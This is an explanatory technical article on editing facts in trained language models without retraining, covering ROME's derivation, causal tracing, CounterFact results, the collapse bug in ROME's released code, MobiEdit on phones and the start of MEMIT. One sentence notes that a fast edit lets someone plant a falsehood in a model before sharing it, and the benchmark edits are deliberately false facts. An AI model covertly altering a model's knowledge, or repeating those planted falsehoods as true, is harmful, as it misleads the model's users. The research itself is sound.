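# Editing what a language model knows without training it, and whether such edits can be trusted in deployed systems

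## What it means to edit a model without training it

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts that a trained language model states, without training the model again. A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are the numbers inside it. A small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and a large one has many billions.

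Training sets the numbers inside a model, called its weights. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error. It then computes the gradient, which gives how the error would change if each weight moved a little. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards through the model from the error to the weights, and takes much more memory than a forward pass, which is an ordinary run from question to answer. The software then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with more text.

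Once the developer finishes training the model, its weights are fixed, and nothing users type changes them. According to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), improving the model again takes people who understand training, large clusters of computers and a training pipeline. Users can change the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, but this affects its answers only while that prompt is in use.

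Facts go out of date, as when a country elects a new president, an example given in *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025). A model can also be wrong from the start, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies editing as a way to correct a model's answers to questions it has already failed. Editing can also add personal information, and *MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) aims to have a phone's assistant remember its owner's address. In each case the operator, meaning whoever runs the model, wants to change about one sentence's worth of information, and training is poorly suited to such a small change. Retraining from scratch is slow and expensive. Additional training on a handful of examples is shorter, but the model may fit those examples too closely and lose abilities it had before, as *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes.

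### A fact and its replacement

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit keeps the first two and swaps the third, which *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, writes as (s, r, o → o*). Take a model whose training text ends in 2024. The edit it needs is

(the United States, president, Joe Biden → Donald Trump).

Wang and colleagues demonstrated their editing software on the same question, with Joe Biden as the *new* object, so edits like this also go out of date. The triple also contains no date, so it doesn't specify that a properly edited model should still answer "Joe Biden" when asked who was president in 2022.

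### How a transformer gets from the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the words "The president of the United States is", a transformer first cuts them into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their result to the vector they received. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*,

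$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where h is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "Joe" comes out on top, the model typically writes "Joe", adds it to the text and runs again to get "Biden".

Where in all this is the fact? Many editing methods start from an answer that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed. An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple function f between them:

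$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Each row of K can be read as a key and the matching row of V as its value. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key to get a coefficient for each one. Its output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its coefficient, so a lookup returns a blend of entries instead of a single one.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by taking ten from each of the sixteen layers of a model trained on Wikipedia text and collecting the 25 text fragments that matched each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text about television shows. The values gave higher scores to particular next words. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that actually followed its key's best fragment in up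 to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 entries in a layer. In at least 68% of the examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single entry, so even on this account no one entry holds "Joe Biden".

Meng and colleagues shifted the view from single rows to the whole second matrix, W. In their usage, which the rest of this text follows, the key vector k is the input that W receives for a subject and the value vector v is the output that W returns for it:

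$$Wk = v$$

In the example, the key k represents "the United States", and the value v contains the information that later steers the answer towards "Joe Biden", along with much else. Editing the fact means changing W so that the same key retrieves a different value. This is difficult because the key represents only the subject, so the same v is also used to answer questions about the country's capital and currency.

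Researchers dispute how far the lookup account holds. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one interpretation of these layers. He et al. contrast it with a rival hypothesis, in which facts are spread across both MLP and attention layers and many facts share the same neurons. If that is right, any change to the weights also disturbs other facts, and the practical question is how much.

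### Measuring an edit

Five measures recur below. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the formal versions of most of them, though names vary from paper to paper.

Edit success (often "reliability" or "efficacy") is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. "Who is the president of the United States?" should now produce "Donald Trump". If x is the edited question, y the target answer and f′ the edited model, Yao and colleagues count how often

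$$\arg\max_{a} f'(a \mid x) = y$$

that is, how often the target is the answer to which the edited model gives the highest probability. Generality is the same count over rewordings, such as "Who leads the United States?"

Locality measures whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after the edit. For example, it should answer "Who is the president of France?" as it did before. Answers are compared with the unedited model's, not with the truth, so a model that repeats its old wrong answer about France still scores full marks. Without this measure, crude methods look excellent. Yao and colleagues applied ordinary gradient training to one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using the CounterFact set of deliberately false facts. Edit success was 99.9%, but locality was 1.0%.

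Portability measures whether the consequences of an edit change along with the edited fact. In the 2023 survey's illustration, the example edit should also change the current US president's party from Democratic to Republican, even though the edit didn't mention parties. Yao and colleagues add two other tests, which ask the same question with another name for the subject ("America") and ask about the relation in reverse ("Which country is Donald Trump president of?"). Portability can be very low even when other scores are high. Wang and colleagues tested MEND, an editing method that relies on a separately trained network, on the seven-billion-weight LLaMA-2, and found 94% edit success, 97% locality and 0.14% portability. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts logical consequences under generality,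 so its generality test is harder than one that uses only rewordings.

General ability is performance on tasks unrelated to any edit. For example, an edited model should still answer "What is 17 times 24?" with 408. Yang and colleagues treat general ability separately from locality because locality tests are too narrow to reveal all the damage. The damage can also take forms other than wrong facts. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some edited models repeat themselves, or produce the edit's target whenever the subject comes up. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president of the United States might also name him as the country's capital.

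All five depend on how many edits the model has received. Many experiments make a single edit, test it, and restore the original weights before making the next, which no operator would do. Batch editing makes many edits at once. Sequential editing makes them one after another on the same model, which most closely resembles keeping a deployed system up to date.

### What counts as training

From here on, a training-free edit is one that changes what a trained model outputs without running a training loop over its weights or training a separate editor. The model's weights include any that someone adds to it.

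Fine-tuning clearly does not count as editing without training, because it runs the training loop again on less text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds small matrices, but it sets those matrices with a loop of gradient steps. WISE keeps new facts in additional weights, which it also sets with a loop of gradient steps. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not count either, because it backpropagates through the complete model and adjusts the weight changes themselves at every step.

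MEND does not avoid training altogether, because it first requires training a second network on a collection of edits. That network then converts the gradient for a new fact into a weight change, which makes each edit very fast. Wang and colleagues timed ten edits on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA at 6.4 seconds for MEND and 188 seconds for ROME, a method that writes a fact into one MLP matrix by formula. These times do not include training MEND's second network.

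### The methods in order of what they compute

The least invasive way to edit a model is in-context editing, which adds a sentence to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, an operator might write "The president of the United States is Donald Trump" ahead of the user's question. The operator can put the sentence in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation, or use retrieval, in which software searches a store of facts and adds those relevant to the question. IKE, one of the best-known versions, adds worked examples along with the fact. Some restate the fact, some reword it, and some show that the answer to an unrelated question stays the same. MeLLo, another well-known version, also prompts the model with facts from a store of edits. Because these methods don't need access to the weights, they work on commercial models that outsiders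 can reach only through a chat window or a programming interface.

Even when the language model is frozen, another part of the system may have been trained. The retriever is often a learned model itself, and *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) is named after a technique for training one.

The next method stores edits in a table outside the model and leaves the weights frozen. When a question matches an entry, the entry overrides part of the normal computation. In GRACE, the entry replaces one of the model's internal vectors. Looking up an entry takes a forward pass and a comparison, but creating one can take more computation because memory methods commonly use gradients to find the replacement vector. SERAC, an earlier related method, trains both a classifier that detects matching questions and a second model that answers them, so it falls outside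 the definition of editing without training.

Some methods do change the weights and still use forward passes only. Qi (2025), in *QF*, gives the cleanest example. Applied to the president, it would work like this. In the first pass the model reads the sentence about Donald Trump together with the question and, having the answer in front of it, answers correctly. Software records two vectors at a chosen layer: u, the input to the matrix W, and v, the part of the layer's output that does not come through W. In the second pass the model reads the question without the sentence, which gives u′ and v′. The aim is a new matrix W′ with which the unaided pass produces the same output as the aided one:

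$$Wu + v = W'u' + v'$$

Many matrices satisfy this, and QF takes the one closest to W, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared changes. That has an exact solution:

$$W' = W - \frac{\left(W(u'-u) + (v'-v)\right)u'^{\top}}{u'^{\top}u'}$$

A solution of this kind is called a closed-form update because it comes from solving an equation once, not from repeated small steps. The condition keeps the change to the matrix small but does not protect what the matrix returns for other inputs, so its output for any input that resembles u′ will shift as well. A question about the president of France might well produce such an input. Qi's evidence consists of eight queries to a model with 1.5 billion weights, about the founder and address of a small company, with the founder of Alibaba as the only check on older knowledge. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not settle how serious the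 side effects are or establish a success rate.

MobiEdit falls between this group and the methods that use gradients. Lu and colleagues follow ROME, which needs a target value vector, but they search for that vector without backpropagation. They nudge it in random directions, run the model forward after each nudge, and estimate the gradient from the differences in error. The search takes about twenty times as many steps as one with real gradients, but it runs on phone chips that support only forward passes. On a three-billion-weight model, edit success was 80.1%, about 14 points below the best methods that use backpropagation, and portability was 51.4%. An edit took 25.5 minutes and 6.2 gigabytes of memory. Lu and colleagues call the procedure training without backpropagation, but it counts as training-free by the definition above, because the search adjusts a single vector and the weights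 stay fixed until the final equation updates them.

In a newer kind of forward-only edit, another AI model decides which weights to change. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reported that researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small Qwen model this way, targeting its skill at mathematics rather than a fact. The rules for such work can be stricter than any others in this field. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's Claude as the editor, the instructions forbid gradients, optimisers and any fitting of weights to targets. QF would presumably break the last rule, because its equation fits a matrix to a target output.

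The most computationally demanding edits that still count as training-free use gradients to find a target, then change the weights with a closed-form equation. ROME is the standard example. With all weights fixed, it uses a gradient search to find a value vector that makes the network answer "Donald Trump", then writes that vector into a weight matrix with a single equation. MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend this method to many facts. Although the search changes no weights, it needs a lot of memory because backpropagation has to store intermediate results. Lu and colleagues put this at over 10 gigabytes for ROME on their three-billion-weight model, more memory than most phones have.

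### Reading the label

A method described as "training-free" can still use gradients. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training-free method that has no training loop but runs a backward pass for every fact to obtain a gradient. ROME can also be correctly described as both training-free and gradient-based. *UltraEdit*'s comparison of methods marks ROME's whole family as training-free, while Qi lists ROME among the methods that depend on gradients, and the 2025 paper on dynamic retrieval classifies it under gradient-based updates.

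Papers classify memory methods even less consistently. Gu and colleagues mark them as a family that needs training, because someone has to train the entries. Wang and colleagues record "no" for GRACE in a column headed "Additional Train", which covers only whether some other component needs training before the first edit. They record "yes" for IKE in the same column, although they describe it as working without gradients. A reader who wants to know what resources an edit needs, or whether a given operator could carry it out, has to check the algorithm rather than the label. The table does this for the main methods in the later sections and lists those outside the definition at the bottom.

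| Method | What changes | What each edit computes | What needs training first | Training-free here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt; in-context editing (IKE, MeLLo) | The prompt | Nothing, or a search for text to add | Nothing, or a retriever | Yes, if the retriever already exists |
| GRACE | A lookup table beside the model | Gradients, to fill an entry | Nothing | Yes, but close to the line |
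| GPT-6 Astra editing Qwen | Weights that Astra selects | Forward passes | Nothing beyond the two finished models | Yes |
| ROME | One MLP matrix | Gradients for a target vector, then one equation | Nothing | Yes |
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | MLP matrices in several layers | Gradients for target vectors, then equations | Nothing | Yes |
| UltraEdit | Selected weight matrices | One backward pass per fact, then an equation | Nothing | Yes |
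| MEND | Selected weight matrices | A gradient, which a second network converts | The second network | No |
| WISE | Additional weights | A training loop over those weights | Nothing | No |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | The model's weights, or small added matrices | A training loop | Nothing | No |

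## One fact written by formula: ROME and the Eiffel Tower

ROME is short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng and colleagues built it in 2022 mainly to test a theory of where transformers store facts, and they did not intend it as a practical way of updating models on a large scale. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MobiEdit all build on it nonetheless. Its standard example is a deliberately false edit:

(Eiffel Tower, city, Paris → Rome).

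On their project page, Meng and colleagues edit GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then answers a question about travelling from Berlin as if the tower stood there. After the same edit, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, placed the tower "right across from St. Peter's Basilica". Neither Berlin nor the basilica appears in the edit, so it affected more than the one sentence.

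The procedure has four steps. Someone chooses a layer once for each model. Then, for each fact, software computes a key for the subject, searches for a value that produces the new answer, and writes the pair into one matrix.

### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt several times, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the clean run, software stores every internal vector. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer. The software then repeats the corrupted run many times, each time putting back one clean vector at one token and one layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about the fact. The measure is the indirect effect:

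$$IE = P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise, one clean vector restored}) - P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored these outputs in runs of ten neighbouring layers. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer.

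From this they inferred that middle MLP layers look up facts about the tower while the model processes the token "Tower", and that attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the sentence. They chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for editing. The pattern is an average, and some facts depart from it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows", rather than the last.

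### The key and the value

The key k\* is the vector that enters the matrix W at the token "Tower". It varies with the words that come before, so ROME averages it over N short random texts x placed in front of the subject s:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model generates these prefixes itself. The published settings use twenty, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Leaving them out lowered ROME's combined score on its main benchmark only from 89.2 to 86.1, but the prefixes later turned out to be central to ROME's worst failure.

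The value v\* is the output that should come back for this key. To find it, software treats the MLP layer's output at "Tower" as a free vector z, holds all the weights fixed, and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most twenty steps. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

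where p is the prompt about the tower's city, p′ is "The Eiffel Tower is a", and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. D_KL measures how far two probability distributions differ, so the second term penalises any z that changes how the model continues p′. It is there to keep the Eiffel Tower a tower.

That gives little protection, because the model uses the same key for every other fact about the tower and the search checks only one neutral sentence. Meng and colleagues call the resulting fault "essence drift". After they edited GPT-2 XL to credit the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

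### Deriving the write

One step remains: to find a matrix W′ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Suppose the columns of K are all the keys the layer has stored and the columns of V are their values. ROME assumes that training has already made W the best fit between them, the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a matrix satisfies the normal equations of least squares:

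$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The new matrix should minimise the same error subject to one condition, W′k\* = v\*. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ with one entry for each row of the condition:

$$L(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(W'k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

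Subtracting the normal equations removes V. With C = KKᵀ, which is symmetric and which ROME assumes to be invertible, what remains is

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Putting this W′ into the condition W′k\* = v\* fixes Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now.

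The formula uses C, the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, in place of a list of the model's stored keys and values, which nobody has. C records how large ordinary keys are in each direction and how their components vary together. Meng and colleagues estimated it once from 100,000 key vectors, collected while the model processed Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the result, because the constant cancels.

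C also determines what the edit protects. Because W was already the best fit, the extra error that W′ introduces equals ‖(W′ − W)K‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs over ordinary keys. ROME minimizes that total while storing the new fact. QF, the forward-only method described earlier, has the same form with C replaced by the identity matrix, so it treats all directions alike.

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. For any other key q, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀq, so q affects only the size and sign of the shift along a fixed line. If the key for a question about the Louvre overlaps with the tower's key, the output gets a smaller version of the shift that turned Paris into Rome.

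### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Take

$$W = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad C = \begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{bmatrix}3\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

Before the edit W returns every key unchanged. The entries of C mean that ordinary keys have an average squared size of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so (1, 0) is the common direction and (0, 1) the rare one. The formula then gives:

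- C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- v\* − Wk\* = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- Λ = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0)

$$W' = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1.6\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.25&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The edited matrix stores the new fact, since W′k\* = (1.4 + 1.6, 0 + 1) = (3, 1). The output for the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.4, to (1.4, 0), while the output for the rare key (0, 1) shifts four times as much, by 1.6, to (1.6, 1).

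With the identity in place of C, the result would be [[2, 1], [0, 1]], which shifts the output for each key by 1. Weighted by how large ordinary keys are in each direction, the squared disturbance would be 4 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 5, compared with 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2 for ROME. The formula lowers the average disturbance by moving it to directions that Wikipedia text seldom uses, so it helps less when an operator's questions are unlike Wikipedia.

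### CounterFact and the results of 2022

An older benchmark, zsRE, could hardly detect side effects. Its unrelated questions covered such a wide range of topics that every method scored between 23% and 25% on them, about the same as the unedited model. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, each tested with two rewordings of the edited statement and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still right. For the Eiffel Tower, those subjects might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which the edited model should still place in Paris.

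The table gives scores for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one low score pulls it down.

| Method | New answer beats old | Same, reworded | Neighbours keep old answer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
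| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Only ROME did well on both rewordings and neighbours. On GPT-J its combined score was 91.5, against 68.7 for the best alternative. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact, though they tended to find them less fluent. An edit took about two seconds on one graphics card, so someone could quickly plant a falsehood in a model before sharing it.

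These were strong results for 2022, but the scoring is lenient. An edit counts as successful if "Rome" becomes more probable than "Paris", even when another word is more probable than both. ROME scores far lower when a model has to write out its answers to ordinary questions. Meng and colleagues also point out that ROME works in only one direction. If an edit teaches a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark, the model still needs a second edit to answer when the question starts from Seattle.

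### Whether tracing finds the right layer

Using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each with ROME at nine layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and MEMIT edit.

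ROME's edits still achieved 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

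These figures need careful reading because nearly every layer scores above 96%, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The failure at the last layer presumably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for rewordings and neighbouring subjects, where ROME does less well. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, including its use of noise, and tracing still added only about three percentage points. They tentatively suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

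Some of the original analysis still holds. Edits work better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, as tracing suggested. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each layer of GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best around layer 18, inside the region that tracing had identified. An average over many facts can therefore point to a workable region, even if a trace of one fact is little help in deciding where to edit that fact.

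Later studies are split on how well tracing identifies the layers to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower fact with three wordings of the prompt, and the peak fell at layers 16, 12 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Tracing did identify the better layers in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) selects layers using gradients instead.

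Even where tracing works, its result may not hold for another version of the same model. In *Moir* (2026), the peak in a Qwen3 model's trace moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It is safer to test edits at several layers of the exact model in use and measure the results than to rely on a trace.

### Single edits that wreck a model

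A badly chosen layer weakens an edit, but a fault in ROME's released code could break the model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model stopped producing coherent text.

They then applied each CounterFact edit on its own to the original weights and measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary human text badly. They counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. In each model, that is under 0.4% of the dataset, few enough for average scores to hide them.

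In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75% to 52%, barely better than guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 61% to zero. Locality tests could miss this damage completely. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which reassigned an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score even though perplexity reached 6,275.

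In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the fatal edits concerned a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as Canada, Minecraft or Flickr. People are likely to want to edit subjects like these.

Two groups independently found the cause. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, compared the published formula with the published code and found that they differed. The code used the averaged key k\* in some places and, in others, a key k° taken from the prompt with no prefix:

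$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk^{\circ})\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k^{\circ}}$$

The denominator is always positive when the formula uses a single key, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, and dividing by it then produces an enormous change. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the denominator in GPT-2 XL. It averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that wrecked the model, while the numerator only about doubled.

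The small example from before shows how bad this gets. Keep k\* = (1, 1), but suppose that without a prefix the subject gives k° = (1, −0.24). The denominator is now 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, and the faulty formula yields

$$W' = \begin{bmatrix}51&200\\31&125\end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix still maps k° to exactly (3, 1), so the edit would pass a test of the edited question. But the common key (1, 0), which used to map to itself, now maps to (51, 31).

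The two keys differ so much for these subjects because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process text from left to right. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, so its internal vectors look quite unlike those of later tokens. When a one-word subject starts a prompt, its unprefixed key has this unusual form, while its prefixed keys are all ordinary. The Eiffel Tower avoids the problem because its key comes from "Tower", which is never the first token. Llama 2 mostly avoids it too, because its software places a special marker at the start of every text. Yang and colleagues could make it collapse on such subjects by removing the marker. Llama 2's own 21 failures involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

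The repair, R-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, as the paper's formula does. Gupta and colleagues tested it on GPT-J with 5,000 CounterFact edits. When each edit started from a fresh model, the combined score rose from 89.3 to 92.2. When they made all 5,000 edits in sequence on the same model, the final score was 57.5 with the original code and 80.2 with R-ROME. The sudden collapses disappeared, but a slower decline remained. After the sequence, neighbouring subjects kept their old answer in only 59.5% of cases, where choosing at random between the old and new answers would give 50%. Performance on other tasks also still falls as edits accumulate.

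The repair also doesn't make the dangerous edits work. When Yang and colleagues applied it to the cases that had caused collapse, GPT-2 XL did not collapse, but it produced the new fact only 5.2% of the time, and GPT-J only 30.6%. The plain question still produces the unusual key k°, and the repaired formula doesn't store the new fact under that key. Placing random text before the question raised both figures to 100%, but generality rose only to 17% and 33%. The problem is probably smaller in a chat product than in these tests, because the system prompt comes before the user's question and a subject would rarely be the first token. Anyone still running ROME from the 2022 code should still check which key it uses and measure perplexity after each edit.

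### Editing on a phone

With the write repaired, the largest cost in ROME is the gradient search for v\*. Lu and colleagues keep the rest of the method in MobiEdit (2025) and replace the gradient of the loss 𝓛 with the forward-pass estimate described earlier:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i^{+} - \ell_i^{-})\,u_i, \qquad \ell_i^{\pm} = \mathcal{L}(v \pm \varepsilon u_i)$$

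Each u is a random direction and ε is a small step, so ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the losses after a step forwards and a step backwards along u. The value vector v then moves slightly against ĝ.

The neural-network chips in phones work best with 8-bit or 16-bit integers, so MobiEdit rounds all the weights except those in the edited layer and the layer before it. Rounding tends to spoil backpropagation because the errors multiply from layer to layer, but the forward-only estimate contains only the rounding errors from two complete runs of the model.

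A rough gradient requires extra steps, but two shortcuts recover some of the time. The software checks at intervals whether the model already gives the new answer and stops if it does, which cuts the average time by over 40%. It also reuses its computations for the random prefixes, which saves another 20 to 30%.

Lu and colleagues compared MobiEdit with ROME on three phones, using each to edit facts from the zsRE dataset into a Qwen model with three billion weights. ROME needed 46.1 gigabytes of memory, while MobiEdit needed 6.2.

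| Phone | ROME, time | MobiEdit, time | ROME, energy | MobiEdit, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi K60 Pro | 76 min | 32 min | 0.25 J | 0.023 J |
| Xiaomi K70 | 71 min | 25 min | 0.24 J | 0.018 J |
| OnePlus 13 | 54 min | 20 min | 0.18 J | 0.014 J |

The absolute energy figures can't be right. The table gives the number in joules, while the text gives the same number in kilojoules. Even the larger value, 0.018 kilojoules over 25 minutes, averages about 12 milliwatts, far below what a busy phone processor draws. The relative saving of roughly 11 to 13 times may still hold.

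The comparison also overstates MobiEdit's advantage. ROME ran on the phones' general-purpose processors and MobiEdit on their neural chips, so some of the saving comes from the hardware. The 46 gigabytes were measured with software that doesn't optimise memory for training, and only a little over 10 of those gigabytes store the intermediate results of backpropagation. None of the three phones has more than 24 gigabytes, so ROME's times are presumably estimates. The version published at a 2026 conference adds a Llama model of similar size. In it, Lu and colleagues revised the overall savings against earlier methods to a factor of 7.1 for memory, 15.8 for energy and 3.4 for waiting time.

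Twenty minutes is a long time for an assistant to spend learning its owner's address, since the address could be added to the prompt immediately. Lu and colleagues reply that an edit doesn't slow down later answers, and that models small enough for a phone are often poor at using facts from a prompt. For now, MobiEdit handles only simple subject-object pairs. Its published formula uses the averaged key throughout, but ROME's published formula did too.

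## From thousands of facts to millions: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time, but an operator may have thousands to correct, and repeating ROME for each one soon fails. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to insert increasingly long lists of CounterFact facts into GPT-J, and the scores were already falling at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 50.2% of cases, which is about chance. Their alternative, MEMIT, writes the whole list at once.

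### MEMIT: one equation for a whole batch

ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT drops that condition and makes the total squared error as small as possible, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the major difference between the two. Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the keys and values already in the layer, so that C = K₀K₀ᵀ as before, and let the columns of K and V be the keys and values of the new facts. The new matrix W′ minimises

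$$\|W'K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|W'K - V\|^2$$

and the normal equations for this problem are

$$W'(C + KK^{\top}) = V_0K_0^{\top} + VK^{\top}$$

Now write W′ as W + D. MEMIT keeps ROME's assumption that training left W as the best fit to the old pairs, which means WC = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves

$$D\,(C + KK^{\top}) = (V - WK)K^{\top}$$

With R = V − WK, the gap between the outputs wanted and the outputs the layer gives now, the update is

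$$D = RK^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

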